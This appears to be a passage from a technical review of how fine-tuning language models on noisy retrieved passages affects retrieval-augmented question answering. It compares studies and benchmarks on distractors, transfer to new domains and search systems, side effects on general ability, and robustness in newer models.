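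A loss confined to confident errors would be much harder to detect. If the model were confidently wrong on 4% of the questions and training halved how often passages corrected it, the gold score would fall by two points, which is less than the standard error of about three points for one model's score on 200 test questions. Some scores did fall when the share of distractors in training rose from 0% to 50%, including Vicuna-13B's on MuSiQue (from 53.8 to 48.9) and Llama-2-13B's on AmbigQA (from 80.0 to 76.8). However, the models trained with 50% distractors also saw half as many gold passages, which could also lower their scores.

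The training passages also differed. Shen and colleagues chose distractors that shared few words with the answer, so the model could often detect that a passage contained no suitable answer. Some of Li and colleagues' noisy passages were harder to recognise because they contained the answer string without supporting it. By the reasoning about *r* and *m*, a model that can recognise bad passages should ignore only those, while a model that can't has more reason to ignore passages in general.

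The length of training may also matter. Shen and colleagues trained on about 3,000 examples in batches of 64, or about 47 updates, while Li and colleagues used more than 200,000 examples. If reliance on passages rises before it falls, as Goyal and colleagues found, a short run could end before the fall. Testing Shen and colleagues' models on passages that correct confident errors, at several points in a longer run, would show whether this happened.

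### Changing the evidence and keeping the question

A practical way to run such a test, used in recent evaluations, is to repeat the same question several times and change only the evidence, so that differences in question difficulty can't explain the result.

In *GRACE*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built five versions of each of 4,028 questions. The evidence is a set of linked facts from Wikidata, and the model chooses from the same four answers in every version. One example asks for the currency of the country whose capital is Paris.

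| Version | Change to the evidence | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | Euro |
| Broken | Removes a fact that the answer depends on | Insufficient information |
| Type matching | Adds similar but wrong candidates, such as a former currency | Euro |
| Topological | Adds well-connected but irrelevant facts | Euro |
| Swapped | Replaces the euro with the French franc | French franc |

When Pham and colleagues told a Qwen model which facts seemed relevant, its accuracy rose on every version that still supported an answer. It fell on the broken version, where the remaining facts were on topic but no longer sufficient, and an average score would have hidden this drop. Adding a check for sufficiency raised accuracy on the broken version to 67.9%, from 55.4% with neither aid, but the system then declined to answer too often when similar candidates were present.

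GRACE would need some changes to test noise training. It doesn't sort questions by what the model remembers, so a correct "Euro" could come from the model's memory or from the passage. In the broken version, GRACE marks "Euro" wrong even if the model knows it, whereas RetRobust trains models to answer from memory in that case. An experimenter could collect closed-book answers first and use them to decide which choice counts as correct. The swapped version also needs to be paired with passages that make true corrections. Only 4.7% of the questions concern the present status of something, so few of the swaps could be mistaken for real updates.

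Du (2026), in *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?*, takes questions that a model has answered wrongly and adds missing evidence, deletes passages that don't support the answer, or does both. For example, a Qwen model answered "2017" when asked where the composer of the film *Far from the Madding Crowd* died, but answered "New York City" after the missing evidence was added.

Adding evidence corrected 197 of the 600 failures where some evidence was missing. Deleting unhelpful passages corrected 162 of 1,190 failures. In a separate sample, Du compared each edit with a sham edit that changed the prompt's length in the same way but inserted irrelevant text. Adding evidence did better than its sham edit by 22.3 percentage points, and deleting passages did better by 10.1, so the content of the passages explains much of the effect.

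Du's two edits are well suited to testing noise training, which Du did not study. If training teaches a model to ignore only unhelpful passages, deleting them should make less difference than before, while adding good evidence should help as much as it did before. If the model learns to ignore passages in general, both edits should make less difference. The experimenter would have to fix the set of questions before training, because a trained model fails on different questions, and testing it only on its own failures would mix the effect of changing the questions with the effect of training.

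*CUE-R* found that, for questions that depend on several facts, removing both supporting passages harmed answers far more than removing either one. A model may reach the answer from whichever passage remains, so an experimenter who removes only one could wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the removed passage.

Results from one model don't carry over reliably to another. Du ran the edits on four models and compared them in pairs on the questions both models had failed. The same edits succeeded and failed on both models for only 67.5% to 76.5% of these questions, and for 53.8% to 69.1% of those that lacked evidence. A study of noise training therefore has to run every version of every question on the original model, the control and the trained model.

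## Whether the training carries over to new noise, domains and models

Most of the experiments so far tested models on the same kinds of questions and passages they were trained on. Deployed systems rarely stay that close to their training data, because users ask about new subjects, developers change the search system, false pages appear in the index, and newer language models replace old ones.

### New questions and subjects

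Yoran and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA together, then tested it on two datasets not used in training, Bamboogle and Fermi. Bamboogle questions require several facts, such as the top airspeed of the third-fastest bird. Fermi questions ask for rough estimates, such as how many high fives LeBron James has given. The table shows F1 on Bamboogle. The prompt had one worked example for the fine-tuned models and four for the model without fine-tuning. None of the examples included passages.

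| Passage at test time | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned without passages | Fine-tuned on top-ranked only | Fine-tuned on the RetRobust mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 40.8 | (not tested) | (not tested) |
| Top-ranked | 68.0 | 57.4 | 61.3 | 64.7 |
| Low-ranked | 41.4 | 33.1 | 39.2 | 42.0 |
| Random | 39.5 | 29.8 | 38.4 | 43.6 |

The mixture beat training on top-ranked passages by 3 to 5 points, a wider margin than on the training datasets. But Bamboogle has only about 120 questions, and the 38.4 in the last row has a standard deviation of 4.8 points across three runs.

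The untrained model was harder to beat, scoring 3.3 points above RetRobust with top-ranked passages but 4.1 points below it with random ones. Fine-tuning may have weakened the model's recall on unfamiliar questions, since the version trained without passages scored 6.6 points below the untrained model when neither saw a passage. The difference in worked examples may account for some of that gap. With random passages, the untrained model achieved the highest score of all (47.4) when a separate model checked whether the passage supported the answer.

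On Fermi, random passages lowered the untrained model's score from 27.7 to 22.1, while RetRobust scored 27.6 with random passages. But training on top-ranked passages alone gave 27.9, so the irrelevant passages in RetRobust's training mixture did not improve the score on Fermi.

Researchers at EPFL and Naver Labs Europe ran a much larger test in *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025). They fine-tuned three models on about 450,000 general-knowledge questions, each with five search results and usually a very short correct answer. They also tried replacing the lowest-ranked results with random documents, and the short answers with longer ones that a teacher model, Mistral-7B, wrote from the same five documents. The table shows the percentage of Llama-3.2-1B's responses that a judge model marked correct.

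| Training | General knowledge | Biomedical | Web search | Context-critical | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 59 | 53 | 44 | 52 |
| Short answers | 65 | 63 | 68 | 41 | 42 |
| Short answers, random documents added | 61 | 62 | 67 | 40 | 41 |
| Teacher's answers | 64 | 67 | 70 | 49 | 61 |
| Teacher's answers, random documents added | 60 | 66 | 69 | 46 | 59 |

The context-critical questions are about film plots, course syllabuses and technical support, and a model can rarely answer them from memory. The long answers cover finance, cooking, science and similar subjects.

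Standard fine-tuning on short answers lowered the score by 10 points on long answers and 3 on context-critical questions. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B also each lost 12 points on long answers. The researchers conclude that standard fine-tuning does not generalise beyond its training data.

The results for individual datasets suggest that much of the small model's failure came from learning to answer in a few words. The model got worse on the six long-answer datasets and on the technical support questions, which also have long reference answers. It improved on the other five, including the film plots and syllabuses. On the long-answer datasets, its responses contained 42% of the words in the reference answers before training and 5% afterwards. The model may therefore have read unfamiliar documents as well as it did before training.

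### Why a teacher's answers might help

The researchers give two reasons. An instruction-tuned model already writes full sentences with explanations, so training on the teacher's answers changes its style less than training on bare names and dates does. The teacher's answers also explain how the documents lead to the conclusion, much as RAFT's do, but they don't require a gold document for every question.

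A third reason is that the teacher's answer is more likely than the dataset's to reflect the retrieved documents, because the teacher saw the same five documents as the student. The dataset's answer stays the same whatever the search system returns, so some training prompts contain no support for it. But when the documents contain nothing useful, the teacher may still answer from its own memory.

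The teacher's greater knowledge probably isn't the whole explanation. Mistral-7B is slightly smaller than Llama-3-8B, yet training on its answers raised the larger model's score on long answers from 61% to 67%. The students also made better use of relevant documents. Given documents known to be relevant to biomedical questions, Llama-3.2-1B scored 69% before training, 67% after training on short answers and 77% after training on the teacher's answers.

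Automatic measures of faithfulness to the documents are less reliable here, because the trained model scored higher partly by restating the question less often than the untrained model did. The scoring program counted each restatement as a claim that the documents did not support. In one comparison, the program extracted 96 claims containing words such as "question" and "ask" from the untrained model's responses and 15 from the trained model's.

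### New search systems and longer lists of passages

Amiraz and colleagues found that a better search system can return more confusing distractors. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compared BM25, which matches words, with e5, a neural system. On Natural Questions, the top 40 results included a relevant passage 90% of the time with e5 and 73% with BM25. But as the prompt grew longer, accuracy peaked earlier with e5 and then fell faster.

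To find out why, the researchers put one gold passage in the prompt and added distractors from different retrieval systems. Distractors from e5 did the most harm and random passages the least. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro handled random passages but not on-topic ones. For a question about when the south-west wind blows across Nigeria, the first five distractors from e5 were all about Nigeria, while BM25 returned passages on the Gulf Stream and the British climate.

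Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Gemini 1.0 Pro on 50,000 examples, each with the top 40 passages retrieved by e5. The examples came in equal numbers from Natural Questions, a set of conversations, a fact-checking dataset and a multiple-choice exam. On nine unseen datasets, the fine-tuned models beat the ordinary chat versions given the same passages, and their accuracy usually fell less as the number of passages grew. In most cases they also beat models fine-tuned and tested without passages.

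This is good evidence that training on search results carries over to new questions. It is weaker evidence about distractors in particular, because no version was trained only on gold passages, so some of the gain may come from practice with the task. When asked which film features the Dawes, Tomes, Mousley, Grubbs Fidelity Fiduciary Bank, the chat version of Gemma replied with the name of the bank, while the fine-tuned version answered "Mary Poppins".

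Training the models to explain which passages were relevant before answering raised accuracy further on the unseen datasets. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the training explanations and was given the correct answers to do so. When asked in one test question which English chemist discovered the most elements, the model trained only on answers chose William Ramsay, while the one trained on explanations found a passage crediting Humphry Davy with nine and answered correctly.

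The explanations make responses longer, so Jin and colleagues allowed 256 tokens instead of 32. They also instructed Gemini to explain the answer from its own knowledge if no passage supported it. As with Chain-of-Note, some training targets may therefore contain facts that the trained model never learned.

Fine-tuning Gemma on passages from either BM25 or e5 improved its results with all four search systems tested, including Contriever and BGE, which were not used in training. Training on BM25 carried over better to Contriever, whose results are similar to BM25's, and training on e5 carried over better to BGE, which behaves more like e5. Training on a mixture of the two worked best with all four systems. The model probably learned something about each system's typical mistakes as well as how to read passages in general.

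RetRobust also carried over from Google to another search system, ColBERTv2, but the irrelevant passages added little. Yoran and colleagues found that training on a mixture of top-ranked and irrelevant passages beat training without passages by 2.7 points on average, and beat training on top-ranked passages alone by 0.3.

Jin and colleagues compared training on fixed lists of 10, 20 or 40 passages with training on lists of varying length. Training on 40 passages gave the best score on Natural Questions at every prompt length tested, though all the scores lay between about 56% and 61%.

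More training data raised accuracy without making the model much less sensitive to long lists.

| Passages at test time | 5,000 training examples | 50,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.4% | 60.6% | 62.8% |
| 20 | 59.1% | 60.8% | 62.9% |
| 30 | 57.9% | 60.7% | 61.5% |
| 40 | 55.8% | 58.6% | 59.8% |

Going from 10 passages to 40 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points with 5,000 examples, and still lowered it by 2.9 points with 200,000.

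### New kinds of noise

*Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* directly tests whether training on one kind of noise helps with another. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B with random documents in some prompts, then tested it with three changes to the search results. They replaced four of the five documents with random ones, removed the reranker, or supplied twenty results instead of five. The table shows how much of its normal accuracy each version kept on general-knowledge questions.

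| Training | Normal accuracy | Random documents | No reranker | Twenty results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 96% | 96% | 99% |
| Short answers | 65% | 83% | 93% | 95% |
| Short answers, random documents added | 61% | 94% | 95% | 98% |
| Teacher's answers | 64% | 87% | 93% | 95% |
| Teacher's answers, random documents added | 60% | 98% | 94% | 91% |

Training with random documents helped most against random documents, where it raised the share of answers kept by 11 points for both kinds of answer. With the other two changes, which add lower-quality on-topic results, the effect of training ranged from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 4. The pattern was similar on biomedical, financial and technical questions.

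These percentages favour models that start from a low score, such as the untrained one. Multiplying them by normal accuracy gives a rough estimate of the score under each condition. With the teacher's answers, adding random documents to the training raised the estimate from about 56% to 59% when the test documents were random, but lowered it from about 61% to 55% when the model saw twenty real search results, the more common situation. Training on easy distractors like these could therefore make a system worse at handling ordinary search results.

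Carrying over from irrelevant passages to false ones should be harder still, because comparing a false passage with the question does not expose it.

Fang and colleagues' comparison of training methods offers a small test of transfer to a new kind of noise, because RetRobust trains models on irrelevant passages but not on deliberately false ones. A false passage lowered the RetRobust model's F1 by 2.6 points less than it lowered that of the model trained only on gold passages. Some of the benefit carried over, though a difference this small could come from the model relying slightly more on memory.

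Evidence that counterfactual training carries over to other kinds of passages is mixed. It made Neeman and colleagues' model far better at recognising random passages, but slightly lowered the robustness of Li and colleagues' models to irrelevant ones. Both groups trained their models to follow the false passage. RAAT, which trains the model to resist it, did poorly on ordinary search results.

*Beyond Semantic Relevance* has a cleaner design, but it trains a model that scores passages for a separate answering model, using the altered questions described earlier. Some of these questions assume a wrong name, such as Michelangelo as the painter of the Mona Lisa, some express a mistaken belief, and some add an unrelated sentence, perhaps about mantis shrimp eyes.

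The researchers left out one kind of question at a time while keeping the amount of training the same. Without the wrong-name questions, accuracy on that kind fell from 50.2% to 45.4%, but accuracy on questions with an unrelated sentence hardly changed. Without the mistaken beliefs, accuracy on those fell from 53.5% to 45.2%. In both cases, training on the other kinds did not make up for the missing one.

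If the same holds for retrieved passages, a developer should train on every kind of bad passage the system is likely to retrieve. *RbFT* (2025) takes this approach. Its training data includes search results ranked below fiftieth, random documents, and documents that Llama-3.2-3B has rewritten to support a false answer.

### Side effects on other abilities

Developers can mix this training into general instruction tuning rather than add it as a separate last step. Jin and colleagues did this with their 50,000 examples on Gemma-2-9B and compared the result with instruction tuning alone.

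| Test | Instruction tuning only | With the retrieval examples |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 56.9% | 60.3% |
| TriviaQA | 71.6% | 74.8% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 5.90 | 5.60 |

They describe the model's general abilities as maintained, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell by 0.3 points. The drop may be due to chance, but it is not evidence that the training does no harm. The loss on long answers was much larger in the multi-domain experiments, where the training data had no general instructions to preserve the model's usual style.

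### Newer and larger models

The experiments that introduced these methods used Llama-2 or older models, such as T5 and PaLM. Newer models may need less of this training.

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested eleven models without special fine-tuning, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 1,500 questions and 5 to 100 real search results from Wikipedia. They measured how often retrieval did no harm, how often extra passages did no harm, and how little the order of the passages mattered. Every model scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%.

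These scores sound better than they are. The first measure, the no-degradation rate (NDR), counts a question as a failure only if the model is right without passages and wrong with them. If *m* is the share of questions the model can answer from memory and *h* is the share of those answers that retrieval spoils, then

$$\text{NDR} = 1 - m\,h$$

At an NDR of 90%, a model that answers 70% of questions correctly without retrieval loses about one in seven of those correct answers, while one that answers only 20% correctly loses half. This helps explain why some small models scored higher than large ones, since they had fewer correct answers to lose.

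Mistral Large (123 billion parameters) did worse with retrieval than without it, and on about 14% of all questions it answered correctly without passages but incorrectly with them. Cao and colleagues estimate that perfect robustness on this measure would raise its accuracy, and o3-mini's, by 12 percentage points, which is an upper limit on what training could recover. The estimate counts a question as correct if either the closed-book answer or the answer with passages is right, even by a lucky guess.

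Prompting could recover some of the loss. Cao and colleagues had each model draft an answer from memory, then showed it the draft alongside the passages. This consistently improved robustness but tended to lower the best accuracy the models could reach with retrieval. The draft probably made the models less likely to accept a correction from a passage, which is also the main worry about training on noisy passages.

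Other tests of untrained models gave less consistent results. In *FIDES* (2026), Llama-3-8B lost 12.8 points on PopQA when half the documents were random. A method that adjusts the model's word choices as it writes, with no noise training, reduced the loss to 5.7 points. In the multi-domain experiments, Llama-3-8B kept 89% of its accuracy on general questions when four of five documents were random, a loss of about 7 points. The datasets and prompts differed, and Mazuryk and colleagues showed that small changes to the prompt or the length limit can make an effect of noise appear or disappear.

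Reasoning models may already handle plainly irrelevant text well. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning*, GPT-5 was nearly perfect when a prompt included an invented premise irrelevant to the question. Fine-tuning improved GPT-4o on this task but made Llama-3.1-8B worse. The premises were short statements, which are easier to ignore than a page of on-topic search results.

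Current models probably have little left to gain from training on off-topic passages. On-topic distractors still caused models from 2024 and early 2025 to lose some correct answers, and the 2026 results described earlier suggest that conflicting evidence and stray instructions remain harder. The original training method may also be the wrong way to address these problems, since Lee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on noisy prompts lowered the scores of all three reasoning models they tested.

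Developers can keep a separate scoring model when they replace the answering model, but they have to repeat any fine-tuning of the answering model itself. The scorer in *Beyond Semantic Relevance* learned from the answers of a Qwen model but also worked with other models. On altered questions, GPT-4o scored 53.2% with this scorer and 46.9% with an ordinary reranker, and Llama-3-8B scored 46.5% and 42.8%.
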